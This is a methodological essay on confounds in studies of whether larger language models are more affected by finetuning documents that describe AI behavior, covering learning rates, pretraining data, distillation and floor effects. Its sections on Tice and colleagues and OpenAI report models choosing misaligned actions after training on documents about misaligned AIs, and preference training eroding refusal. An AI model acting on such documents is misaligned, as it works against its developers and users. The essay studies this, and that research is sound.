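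For pretraining, researchers often fit a power law in which the best learning rate is proportional to N^−a, where N is the number of parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each of four sizes between 50 million and 400 million parameters. The fitted exponent a was 0.308, close to the 0.32 found in a 2024 study, so a model ten times larger needs about half the learning rate. Its best batch size is about six times larger.

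These laws are less reliable beyond the sizes used to fit them. lucaslingle's *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size* reports that one law was wrong by a factor of four at 4.7 billion parameters. According to *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), large models trained on a lot of data need a higher learning rate than a straight-line extrapolation on logarithmic scales predicts. A law in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), based on models of 2 to 16 billion parameters, did somewhat better. It predicts a rate of about 0.00035 for the much larger Kimi K2, whose developers used 0.0002.

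The best learning rate also depends on the amount of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that it follows a power law in both model size and data size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) kept the model at 208 million parameters and found that the best rate was proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32. If the same exponent held in finetuning, which is uncertain, the best rate for five epochs would be about 40% lower than for one.

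There is less evidence on finetuning, and the model families differ sharply. For Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025, the company's researchers tried a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models, using a dataset of ordinary instructions. They compared full finetuning with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small adapter made of two thin matrices. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives the resulting formula:

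best rate = 0.00005 × M × (2000 / width)^P,

where M is 1 for full finetuning and 10 for LoRA. The exponent P is 0.781 for Llama models but only 0.0775 for Qwen models.

In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) used theory to find which learning rate keeps the change in a layer's output from growing or vanishing as the layer gets wider. For full finetuning, that rate is again proportional to 1/width. For LoRA, it depends on which of the two matrices starts out random and which starts at zero. The rate is proportional to 1/√width if the matrix that multiplies the input starts out random, and to 1/width if the other matrix does and the scaling factor is constant.

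| Rule | Best rate is proportional to | Best rate after a fourfold increase in width |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, hidden layers | 1/width | 25% of the original |
| Chen and colleagues, full finetuning | 1/width | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, LoRA with a random input matrix | 1/√width | 50% |
| Thinking Machines, Llama | width^−0.781 | 34% |
| Thinking Machines, Qwen | width^−0.0775 | 90% |

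The theory and the measurements don't agree well. Thinking Machines used adapters with a random input matrix, so according to Chen and colleagues the best LoRA rate should fall more slowly with width than the best rate for full finetuning. Instead, the two fell equally fast within each family, and the LoRA rate was always about ten times higher. Qwen's exponent is also far from anything the theory predicts. The theory simplifies a lot by assuming one trainable layer and one training example, but it is still unclear why two families of similar design differ so much.

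So a shared learning rate may be nearly harmless when comparing Qwen models but a serious problem when comparing Llama models. There is little evidence for other families. Thinking Machines' *get_lr* function, which applies the formula, returns an error for anything except Llama and Qwen, so it can't be used for GPT-3, Gemma, Mistral or Falcon, all of which appear in studies of document-induced behavior.

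All these rules are meant to minimize loss. Thinking Machines found that the formula's learning rates give a loss within 0.5% of the best, but a small difference in loss could still accompany a large difference in how often a model replies as Pangolin. The company's tutorial, *Sweep case study*, warns that the best values often depend on the task.

### How a shared rate creates a false trend

The following example is invented. A small model and a large model can both reach a document effect of 40 points, so the true size trend is flat. The small model's best learning rate is 0.0001 and the large model's is 0.000025. On either side of the best rate, the effect falls off in a bell curve:

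effect = 40 × exp(−d² / (2 × 0.5²)),

where d is the distance from the best rate in powers of ten. At a rate of 0.00001 the small model is a full power of ten away from its best, so its effect is 40 × exp(−2), or about 5 points.

| Learning rate | Small model | Large model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 for both | 5 points | 29 points | rising |
| 0.00005 for both | 33 points | 33 points | flat |
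| 0.0001 for both | 40 points | 19 points | falling |
| Best rate for each | 40 points | 40 points | flat |

A study that used a learning rate of 0.00001 would report that the effect grows almost sixfold with model size, while one that used 0.0001 would report that it halves. Both studies would have treated the two models identically. Running more seeds would not reveal the mistake, because the same false trend would appear with every seed.

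The best learning rate can realistically differ fourfold between models in some families. The Llama formula gives that difference when one model is about six times as wide as the other, but the Qwen formula doesn't give it for any realistic difference in width. Real curves may also be lopsided. In one LoRA setup that Chen and colleagues tested, training broke down at rates only slightly above the best one, so a rate that is too high could do more damage than the bell curve predicts.

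Training settings have distorted research on model size before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size for a given computing budget grows as the 0.73 power of that budget. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, put the exponent at about 0.5. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the best model is 29 times larger by Kaplan's estimate but only 10 times larger by Hoffmann's. A later analysis of more than 900 training runs found that most of the gap arose because Kaplan's team left the final layer out of its count of computation, used a warmup (the early phase in which the learning rate rises) that was too long for small models, and did not tune the optimizer's settings to each size.

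The same problem affects comparisons of training methods. *Learning Rate Matters* reexamined nine variants of LoRA, several of which had seemed better than the original. With the learning rate tuned for each method, the best results of all the methods were within 1 to 2% of one another.

### The settings in the chatbot study

Berglund and colleagues finetuned all four GPT-3 models at 0.4 times their pretraining learning rates. They chose this multiplier because it had worked on an earlier, simpler version of the task, and did not tune it for these experiments.

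Those pretraining rates are private, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the rates for eight model sizes. EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared benchmark scores to work out which of these sizes correspond to Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Curie, for example, matched the 6.7B model exactly on one measure of how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and was close to it on four others. EleutherAI calls the match suggestive but not ironclad. If it is right, the settings were as follows:

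| Model | Width | Pretraining rate | Finetuning rate (× 0.4) | Pretraining batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.00012 | 0.5 million tokens |
| Babbage | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 | 1 million tokens |
| Curie | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 0.000048 | 2 million tokens |
| Davinci | 12,288 | 0.00006 | 0.000024 | 3.2 million tokens |

The multiplier was the same for every model, but Ada's learning rate was five times Davinci's. This is better than using a single rate, because the wider models got lower ones, but five may not be the right ratio. Davinci is 12 times as wide as Ada, so a 1/width rule would give a ratio of 12, while Qwen's exponent would give only 1.2.

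The pretraining learning rates were meant for batches that grew with model size, but all four models were finetuned on batches of 8 short documents. Thinking Machines describes a rule that, for small batches, the learning rate should vary with the square root of the batch size, though this does not always hold in finetuning. Davinci's pretraining batch was 6.4 times Ada's, so by this rule its rate at Ada's batch size would be another 2.5 times lower. That would make Ada's rate about 12.6 times Davinci's, which is close to the ratio the 1/width rule gives.

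The bell curve from the invented example gives a rough estimate of how much these errors could change the published trend. Suppose the multiplier was exactly right for Davinci. If the correct ratio is 12, Ada's rate was 2.4 times too low, and Ada showed about 75% of the effect it could have shown. If the correct ratio is 1.2, Ada's rate was about four times too high, and it showed about 47%. Ada's published score was 10%, so the larger correction would raise it to about 21%, still well below Davinci's 37%. Ada's rate would have to be off by a factor of more than six to close the gap.

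However, this depends heavily on the width of the curve, which is invented. With a width of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a threefold error would produce the whole difference between Ada and Davinci. The error could also go the other way. If the multiplier suited Ada but was too high for Davinci, the true trend is steeper than the published one. A few runs of Ada and Davinci at different multipliers would have settled this, but OpenAI has since retired both models.

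The LLaMA-1 models in the same study were trained for a single epoch of only 4 or 7 steps, compared with 394 for GPT-3, and at a lower learning rate of 0.00001. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. This limit is about 0.0095 for Davinci and at most 0.00007 for the LLaMA models, less than a hundredth as much. Comparing a LLaMA model with a GPT-3 model of similar size therefore gives very little evidence about the effect of either size or family.

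Thinking Machines advises at least 100 steps of finetuning and says that 1,000 or more usually work best. Yet LLaMA-13B learned to give Quokka's fixed sentence in 98% of its replies. That is a lot to learn in seven updates, so anyone building on the LLaMA results should check the batch sizes against the released code.

Batch size may also confound the comparison between the two LLaMA models, because a run on eight GPUs used twice the batch size of a run on four. If the 13B model was trained on eight GPUs and the 7B model on four, the 13B model had about half as many updates. Their nearly equal scores could then hide a real advantage for the larger model.

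### The Llama models in the teacher study

Meinke and Evans used a learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of 128 and four epochs for both Llama-2 7B and 13B. In the original form of the teacher experiment, the effect fell from 1.46 nats for the 7B model to 0.99 nats for the 13B model. A shared learning rate that was too high for the larger model could produce a fall like this.

The shared learning rate is unlikely to explain why the larger model showed the smaller effect. The two models differ little in width (4,096 and 5,120), and the Llama formula from Thinking Machines gives best rates of about 0.000029 for the smaller model and 0.000024 for the larger. Meinke and Evans used a rate lower than both, and so closer to the 13B model's best rate. If the formula applies to Llama-2, the shared rate slightly favored the larger model. Something else, such as chance or the number of updates, probably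 matters more.

The study also shows that a model and its own baseline can train for the same number of epochs but receive different numbers of updates. A run with 300 teacher profiles and 200 descriptions for each of six countries had 1,500 documents, or about 48 updates over four epochs. The baseline had only the 300 profiles, or about 12 updates. The direction-adjusted measure guards against side effects of the extra updates, but a measure of raw behavior would not.

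With LoRA, the best learning rate can also depend on the size of the adapter. For one common setup, Chen and colleagues derive that an adapter with four times the rank (the inner dimension shared by its two matrices) needs half the learning rate. In another setup, rank doesn't affect the learning rate needed. Zühlke and colleagues used a larger adapter for their 70B Llama model than for their 8B model, so this effect may also influence their comparison.

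### Equal epochs and unequal learning

Even with the best learning rate for each size, models of different sizes learn different amounts from one epoch. Berglund and colleagues tested whether their models could recall the descriptions when asked about a chatbot in wordings not seen in training, and larger models needed fewer descriptions to do so. In pretraining, Yang and colleagues similarly found that, under their rules, a wider model matched or beat a narrower one at almost every point in training, across widths from 256 to 32,768. Larger models seem to learn more from each document, so they probably need fewer passes to memorize a set of documents.

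The measured effect of model size can depend on how many epochs the researchers train for. Suppose a large model can recall the descriptions after one epoch and a small model only after three, and that each model, once it can recall them, acts on them in half its replies. After one epoch, the large model shows the behavior in 50% of its replies and the small one hardly at all. After three epochs, both show it in 50%.

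Whether it is an error to train every size for the same number of epochs depends on the question. In pretraining, a model may see a given document about AI only once or a few times. If larger models learn more from a single pass, they will also pick up more of the behavior it describes, and a study that trains every size for one epoch captures that effect. But if the question is whether larger models are more likely to act on what they have learned, the difference in learning speed confounds the result.

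### Three ways to make the comparison fairer

The most direct remedy is a sweep: train every model size at several learning rates and compare the models at their best. This takes a lot of compute. Seven rates, three seeds and four sizes, each with and without the documents, require 168 training runs, and varying the batch size or the number of epochs adds more.

A sweep can also introduce a bias, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If seven settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points, the best of the seven will average 5.4 points above the true value, and the best of three only 3.4. Researchers who try fewer settings on their largest model would therefore slightly underestimate a rising trend. They can avoid this by retraining at the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only the new scores.

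Researchers also have to decide which learning rate counts as best. The rate with the largest document effect shows how strongly the documents can influence each model. The rate with the lowest loss on unseen text is closer to what developers aim for when they train real models. The two criteria could give different size trends, so it would help to publish the results for every rate.

Stopping each model's training when its loss on the documents reaches the same value takes less compute. This compensates for differences in learning speed, but it biases the comparison against larger models, which are better at predicting ordinary English before training on the documents. Say the small model starts at a loss of 3.0 nats per token, the large one at 2.4, and training stops at 2.0. The small model has improved by 1.0 and the large one by only 0.4. The large model may have learned little about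 Pangolin by then, so a real rise in the behavior with size could look flat or reversed. Matching the loss on the words that carry the new information, such as "German" in a sentence about Pangolin, would be better.

Matching on recall is more closely tied to the question. Researchers would train each model until it can answer, say, 90% of questions such as "What language does Pangolin reply in?", and only then test its behavior. Any remaining difference between sizes would come from how models act on the descriptions rather than how many they remember. But this also removes part of the effect of model size. If larger models show more of the described behavior mainly because they learn faster, a study with matched recall will find a flat trend, even though the larger models would behave differently after ordinary training. Small models will also need more updates to reach 90%, and those updates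 will have more side effects, so each size needs a control trained on unrelated documents for the same number of steps.

The chatbot study comes close to a matched-recall comparison, since even its smallest models learned to recall the descriptions. This is good evidence that faster memorization does not explain the whole rise from Ada to Davinci, but it isn't conclusive, because Berglund and colleagues scored recall by looking for keywords. Two models that both produce the right keyword may still differ in how firmly they have learned the fact, which comparing the probability each gives to the correct answer would reveal. If researchers recorded that probability and the behavior at several points during training, readers could compare model sizes both at equal epochs and at equal recall.

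## Are the models being compared alike in everything but size?

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and those differences can matter more than size. In Meinke and Evans's teacher task, the descriptions shifted Llama-2 7B by 1.46 nats but the 6.7B GPT-3 by only 0.36. These models are nearly the same size, yet the gap of 1.10 nats is about five times the 0.21 nats between the smallest and largest GPT-3. From a starting probability of 20%, these shifts would take Llama-2 7B to 52% and the 6.7B GPT-3 to only 26%.

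In every form of the experiment, Llama-2 7B's effect is at least twice that of the 6.7B GPT-3, and in seven of the eight sets of results it also exceeds that of the 175B GPT-3. A researcher who mixed the two families could therefore find that the effect grows or shrinks with size, depending on which models they chose. For example, it rises from 0.31 nats in the 0.4B GPT-3 to 0.99 in Llama-2 13B, but falls from 1.46 in Llama-2 7B to 0.52 in the 175B GPT-3.

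The amount of pretraining is a likely confound. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports 2 trillion tokens of pretraining for each model, while the GPT-3 paper reports 300 billion. More text can make up for fewer parameters. In *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023), the 13B model beat the 175B GPT-3 on most benchmarks. More pretraining may be why LLaMA-13B also got the best score when the chatbot prompts named Pangolin only indirectly.

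The finetuning differed too. Meinke and Evans trained Llama-2 themselves and give the settings, but they trained GPT-3 through OpenAI's service and don't report the settings for it. All the models learned the 80/20 pattern in the teacher profiles, so GPT-3 was not badly undertrained. But settings strong enough to teach that pattern may still be too weak to teach the descriptions.

The newer davinci-002 was finetuned through the same service, and the confidence interval for its effect runs from 0.07 to 0.85 nats, far below the effect for Llama-2 7B even at the top. If newer pretraining data explained the gap, one might expect davinci-002 to respond more strongly than it did. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because OpenAI has not published what davinci-002 was trained on. A better test would be to finetune Pythia 6.9B, an open model pretrained on about 300 billion tokens,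 using the Llama-2 settings. If its effect were near 0.36 nats, finetuning settings would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

### Differences within one family

Comparing models from a single family removes many but not all of these differences. Some developers give larger models more text. Some also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each token.

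The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists seven times as many training tokens for the 27B model as for the 1B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives about 36 trillion tokens for every size. According to the Llama 3.2 model card hosted by NVIDIA, Meta made the 1B and 3B models by removing parts of a larger model (pruning) and then using distillation to recover the lost performance.

| Family | Pretraining tokens | Distillation |
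|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 1.0 trillion for 7B and 13B, 1.4 trillion for 33B and 65B | None reported |
| Llama 2 | 2.0 trillion for every size | None reported in pretraining |
| Gemma 3 | 2 trillion for 1B, 4 trillion for 4B, 12 trillion for 12B, 14 trillion for 27B | Every size |
| Llama 3.2 | Up to 9 trillion | 1B and 3B, in pretraining |
| Qwen3 | About 36 trillion for every size | Up to 14B, and the 30B mixture-of-experts model, after pretraining |

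Other features can change with size. The smallest Gemma 3 model has no vision encoder, so it can't process images, and it handles a quarter as much text at once as the others. In Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the 1B and 3B models are text-only, while the 11B and 90B models also accept images.

Unequal token counts can create a rising trend on their own. Suppose that size has no influence and that each doubling of pretraining text adds 5 points to the document effect. In Gemma 3, the effect would then exceed that of the 1B model by 5 points at 4B, 13 at 12B and 14 at 27B. A researcher would see a steep rise that levels off and might attribute it to size. Slocum and colleagues included Gemma 3 in their study of implanted facts, so unequal token counts could explain part of any rise within that family.

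The 7B and 13B LLaMA-1 models in the chatbot study were pretrained on the same number of tokens, with the same mix of sources and the same learning rate. Comparing their nearly equal scores is therefore fair as far as pretraining goes, although their finetuning may have differed.

Distillation could work in the opposite direction. A student model learns from its teacher's probabilities, so it may pick up habits that a model its size would not learn from text alone. If this makes small models respond to documents more like large ones, a real increase with size will look smaller. Distillation may also change some abilities more than others, as the title of *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) suggests. Document-induced behavior requires both recall and reasoning, since a model has to remember the description and work out what it implies.

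The problem is worst when only some of the models are distilled. A Llama 3 series that starts at 1B switches from distilled to ordinary pretraining between 3B and 8B, and Meta released no Llama 3 model between those sizes. In Qwen3, the models differ in post-training. The 32B model went through several stages, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, while the models up to 14B learned from the outputs of larger ones. This difference affects studies that finetune the chat versions, but not those that use the base models.

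### Which number counts as the size?

For OpenAI's models, even the parameter count may be a guess. The sizes of Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci come from EleutherAI, which inferred them from benchmark scores. An error in these sizes would matter little. If Curie had 13 billion parameters instead of 6.7 billion, it would move along a logarithmic axis from Ada to Davinci by about a tenth of the axis's length. Newer models are a bigger problem because OpenAI has published no table of sizes and scores to match them against, so we can tell that GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o mini but not by how much.

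In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The largest Qwen3 model has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, so only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active for any one token.

It isn't clear whether total or active parameter count matters for document-induced behavior. Total parameters probably limit how much a model can remember, while active parameters limit how much computation it can do per token. On general benchmarks, a mixture-of-experts model performs like a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) whose size is somewhere between the two counts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that its mixture-of-experts base models match dense models that have five times as many active parameters. By that ratio, Qwen3's 30B model, which has 3 billion active parameters,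 performs like a dense model of about 15B.

The study by Baines and colleagues used models that differ in architecture as well as size. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B are dense, while GLM-4.5-Air is a mixture-of-experts model, as *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes. It has 106 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active.

| Measure of size | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
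| Total parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion | 106 billion |
| Active parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion | 12 billion |
| Dense equivalent, by Qwen3's ratio | 12 billion | 27 billion | 60 billion |

GLM-4.5-Air has no more active parameters than the smallest model in the comparison. Its document effect on the two untrained charter clauses was three times that of Gemma 3 27B, so if size is measured by active parameters, the larger of these two models showed the smaller effect. The models also come from different developers and had different pretraining data, and only the Gemma models were distilled in pretraining. The comparison between Gemma 3 12B and 27B is much less confounded, since the 27B model had only 17% more pretraining tokens. Baines and colleagues also tried Gemma 3 4B but left it out of their main comparisons because midtraining did not change its behavior at any dose they tested.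 Its size may be the reason, but it also had only a third as much pretraining as the 12B model.

Whether size is measured by total or active parameters matters less for the three Nemotron 3 models that O'Brien and colleagues used. All three are mixture-of-experts models, and their developer said that about a tenth of each model's parameters are active. The models therefore have the same order and similar size ratios by either count.

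A few more runs with Qwen3 could show whether active or total parameters better predict the document effect. The 4B, 14B and 30B base models had the same amount of pretraining. The 30B model should behave like the 4B if active parameters determine the effect, and show a larger effect than the 14B if total parameters do.

### Text about AI that the model has already read

The amount of text about AI in a model's pretraining data depends on when the developer collected that data. Most of LLaMA-1's web text came from crawls between 2017 and 2020, and its newest Wikipedia text came from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. More recent models were trained on years of discussion about chatbots, their failures and the risks they pose.

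Tice and colleagues measured how much this background text matters by using a blocklist to remove documents about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhumans. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave the models scenarios with two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want. The 6.9B model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the one trained on filtered data.

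The ordinary text therefore had an effect of about 14 points. When the researchers left that text in and added synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, the rate rose by only 6 more points, to 51%. On questions from a textbook, for which they had written no synthetic documents, these additions made no difference. The rise may have been small because the model had already learned most of what such documents could teach it. If so, the same documents would have a larger effect on an older model that had read less about AI. In a series where the larger models are also newer, this could hide a real increase in the documents' effect with model size.

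Recent models' training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Berglund and colleagues published their chatbot descriptions in September 2023. Meta's model cards give a data cutoff of March 2023 for Llama-3-8B and December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B, the two Llama models that Zühlke and colleagues compared. The larger model may therefore have been trained on facts about some of the chatbots before finetuning began. An easy check would be to ask the model, before finetuning, what language Pangolin speaks. This problem doesn't affect the two chatbots that Zühlke and colleagues invented themselves.

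### The last text before post-training

Small differences late in pretraining can also affect how a model learns afterward. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six versions of it on another 500 million tokens each, using a different source for each version, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six versions then went through the same instruction training and then the same preference training, which taught them to favor whichever of two answers another AI model had rated higher.

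After instruction training, the versions were within about one point of one another in refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Preference training then lowered refusal by 32 points in the version with web text and by 24 points in the one with safety text. When the models were instead trained with reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors, refusal fell by 17 and 6 points, respectively, although both versions learned the arithmetic equally well.

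Matching benchmark scores don't show that two models are alike. Lu and colleagues' versions matched on the usual tests but responded differently to the same training. Models trained on both web text and safety text also lost much less of their refusal behavior when the safety text came last. Developers rarely publish exactly what their models were trained on last, so a researcher comparing two families can't correct for the effect of order.

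One of the six versions is especially relevant to document-induced behavior because its extra text mainly discussed how AI systems should behave, including material from OpenAI's specification for its models. This text gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. In this experiment, worked examples of unsafe answers and their critiques mattered more than general statements about good behavior.

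The advantage of the safety text shrank as the models had more prior pretraining. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion others, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The middle figure is uncertain because the difference had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, but another test supports the pattern. After 49 billion tokens, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, while 5 million had almost none. The effect seems to depend on the added text's share of all the model's training text.

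If the same is true of documents about AI behavior, a fixed number of documents is a smaller dose for a model trained on more data. The 27B Gemma 3 was trained on seven times as much data as the 1B, so the same documents would make up one-seventh as large a share of its training data. That would weaken the effect in the larger model and could cancel out the advantage of its longer pretraining. Lu and colleagues also found the protection in Pythia-1B, but they tested only 1B models, so their results can't show whether size changes any of this. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) suggests that it might. If larger models are better at learning from data that come late in training, finetuning studies may find a steeper rise with size than studies that mix the same documents into pretraining.

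### The same documents in two very different models

Comparing Tice and colleagues' results with OpenAI's may not isolate the effect of size, even though both used some of the same synthetic documents. In Tice and colleagues' 6.9B models, documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. OpenAI later trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of these documents. On the same questions, its models ranked in the same order, but the gaps were smaller. Models trained on either kind of document mostly scored alike on chat tests, and their averages did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acts as an agent.

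It would be easy to conclude that the effect fades in larger models, but far too much else changed:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9B, with 500 billion tokens of pretraining | Size and pretraining unpublished |
| Synthetic documents | 5 billion tokens in pretraining, 500 million in midtraining | 340 million tokens in midtraining |
| Share of the data at that stage | About 1% | 100% |
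| Later training | Instructions and preferences, including safety examples | Mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training |
| How the model answered | After a cue such as "Answer:" | After reasoning |

The timing of the documents probably explains only part of the difference. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites studies in which behavior learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behavior learned later, and OpenAI suggests adding the documents earlier might work better. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of the positive documents by adding them only in midtraining.

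The documents' share of the training data may matter more. OpenAI does not say how many tokens its model was pretrained on. If it was 10 trillion, the documents made up 0.0034% of the model's training data, about a third of the smallest share that Lu and colleagues tested. In the 6.9B models, the midtraining documents alone made up about 0.1%.

Reinforcement learning is another plausible cause. OpenAI reports that the effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. Baines and colleagues saw something similar with model size held fixed. Their documents raised charter-following in a 26B model by 34 points when followed by ordinary finetuning, but by only 8 points when followed instead by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

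Later training can reverse an effect. After Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same instruction and preference training, the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs was less misaligned than the one trained without them. They suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target. OpenAI offers a similar explanation for some of its odd results. On one benchmark, for example, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents.

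OpenAI's experiment is useful evidence that these documents may do little in a model trained with a modern reasoning pipeline, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of size. Measuring that would require repeating the procedure of Tice and colleagues at several sizes, which would be expensive. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A model ten times larger would need roughly 200,000 hours for the same amount of text, and every size needs at least one run with the documents and one without.

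### Suites trained on identical data

A cheaper remedy is to start from a suite, a set of models that a developer has trained on identical data for research. The best known is Pythia, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All its models were trained on the same text in the same order, and the developers also released copies saved at many points during training. Researchers can finetune each size on the same descriptions and compare the results without worrying about differences in token count, distillation or data cutoff. Wang, Griffin and colleagues likewise used models that differed only in scale for one of their tests of implanted facts.

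Some suites also include several versions of one size, which helps separate causes that ordinary releases mix together. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used the Pythia and DataDecide suites to study how one model's preference for an animal passes to another through unrelated training data. In Pythia, the preference passed more strongly between models with the same starting weights but different data orders than between models with different starting weights but the same data order. The difference averaged 2.6 percentage points.

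Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, so chance can make them differ even in a suite that matches everything else. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) suggests by its title that luck in pretraining may decide how a model generalizes from finetuning. If a suite has only one pretraining run per size, finetuning each model with more seeds won't average out this luck, because every finetuning run of a given model starts from the same pretrained weights.

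The same data may also affect models of different sizes differently. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic features. Training was less stable with random order in the smaller models, but the difference shrank in the larger ones. Training on equal amounts of text also gives small models far more tokens per parameter, about 4,300 for Pythia's smallest model and about 25 for its largest. Researchers can give models of different sizes the same total number of tokens or the same number per parameter, but not both.

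Pythia is also old and small. Its largest model has less than a tenth of Davinci's parameters, and its training text dates from 2020 or earlier, so it contains little about AI assistants. This makes it easier to measure what new documents add, but it also makes Pythia a poor stand-in for current models.

Among recent families, the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B probably come closest to differing only in size. They are all dense, had the same amount of pretraining and were then distilled from larger models in the same way. The best learning rate for finetuning also seems to vary little with width in Qwen models, which reduces the other main confound, that one learning rate may suit some sizes better than others. These Qwen3 models cover a 23-fold range of sizes, enough to show a trend as steep as the one Berglund and colleagues found between Ada and Curie.

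## Scores near zero or near the maximum, and differences in general ability

Models that differ only in size can still produce a false trend if the test is too hard or too easy for most of them. In the chatbot study, almost half of the scores behind the published averages are zero. Berglund and colleagues report the following share of correct replies for each task, in percent:

| Model | German | Wrong answer | Antonym | Calling code | Name | Sentiment | Fixed phrase |
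|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (0.4B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Babbage (1.3B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Curie (6.7B) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Davinci (175B) | 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| LLaMA-7B | 9 | 1 | 51 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 76 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 98 |

The researchers rounded the GPT-3 scores to the nearest 10% and the LLaMA scores to the nearest 1%. Twenty of the 42 scores are zero, ten of them from Ada and Babbage. All four GPT-3 models score zero on replying in German and on answering incorrectly, so those two tasks provide no evidence about the effect of size within that family. Davinci and LLaMA-13B score so close to the maximum on Quokka's fixed phrase that they have almost no room to improve.

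Davinci's average is 27 points higher than Ada's, and antonyms and calling codes account for about 19 of those points. In the sentiment task, a reply counts as correct if it contains the right word ("positive" or "negative") and not the other. If the labels are evenly split, a model that picked one at random would score about 50%. Every model scores well below that, so the models mostly failed to name a sentiment at all, and their scores don't measure how well they judge poetry.

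### Leaving out the fixed phrase

Quokka's task is the only one where the description contains the whole answer. Without it, the averages look quite different:

| Model | All seven tasks | Without Quokka |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 2% |
| Babbage | 14% | 2% |
| Curie | 29% | 18% |
| Davinci | 37% | 25% |
| LLaMA-7B | 22% | 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 23% | 11% |

The GPT-3 figures in the last column are approximate because they come from rounded scores. Combining those scores with the more precise published averages gives ranges of 0–3% for Ada, 2–4% for Babbage, 17–20% for Curie and 26–28% for Davinci. The GPT-3 figures therefore still rise with model size, but there is little sign of a rise between Ada and Babbage, the two smallest models.

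The trend reverses in LLaMA-1. The two-point gap removes most of the support this family seemed to give to a rising trend, but a gap that small from three training runs is no evidence that larger models do worse.

One reader of the study attributed the small models' success on Quokka's task to word association. The reader predicted that Davinci could explain the link between the name and the behavior if asked why it gave its reply, but that Ada and Babbage could not. One author agreed that the small models would probably be worse at explaining themselves, but cited the replication on other tasks, where Babbage beat Ada without Quokka, as a sign that small models can do more than the simplest association.

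That reply depends entirely on the replication, since the original tasks show no clear difference between Ada and Babbage once Quokka is excluded. But there is a case for keeping Quokka, because it is the only task that requires no skill such as knowing calling codes, so a low score can't be due to a lack of skill. Its scores also rise at every step in both families. Whether to include it depends on whether the greater concern is that small models lack skills or that they get the right answer by association.

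### What a score of zero can hide

Each score in the table is based on 300 replies, from 100 questions in each of three training runs. A model that performs the task 0.3% of the time would have about a 40% chance of scoring zero. Rounding makes GPT-3's zeros even less precise, since a published zero could be anything below 5%.

These differences can be large in log-odds. A rate of 0.01% and a rate of 1% are 4.6 nats apart, which is more than Davinci's whole increase from 2% to 37%, yet both could appear in the table as zero. Davinci may therefore have been much closer than Ada to replying in German without the published scores showing it.

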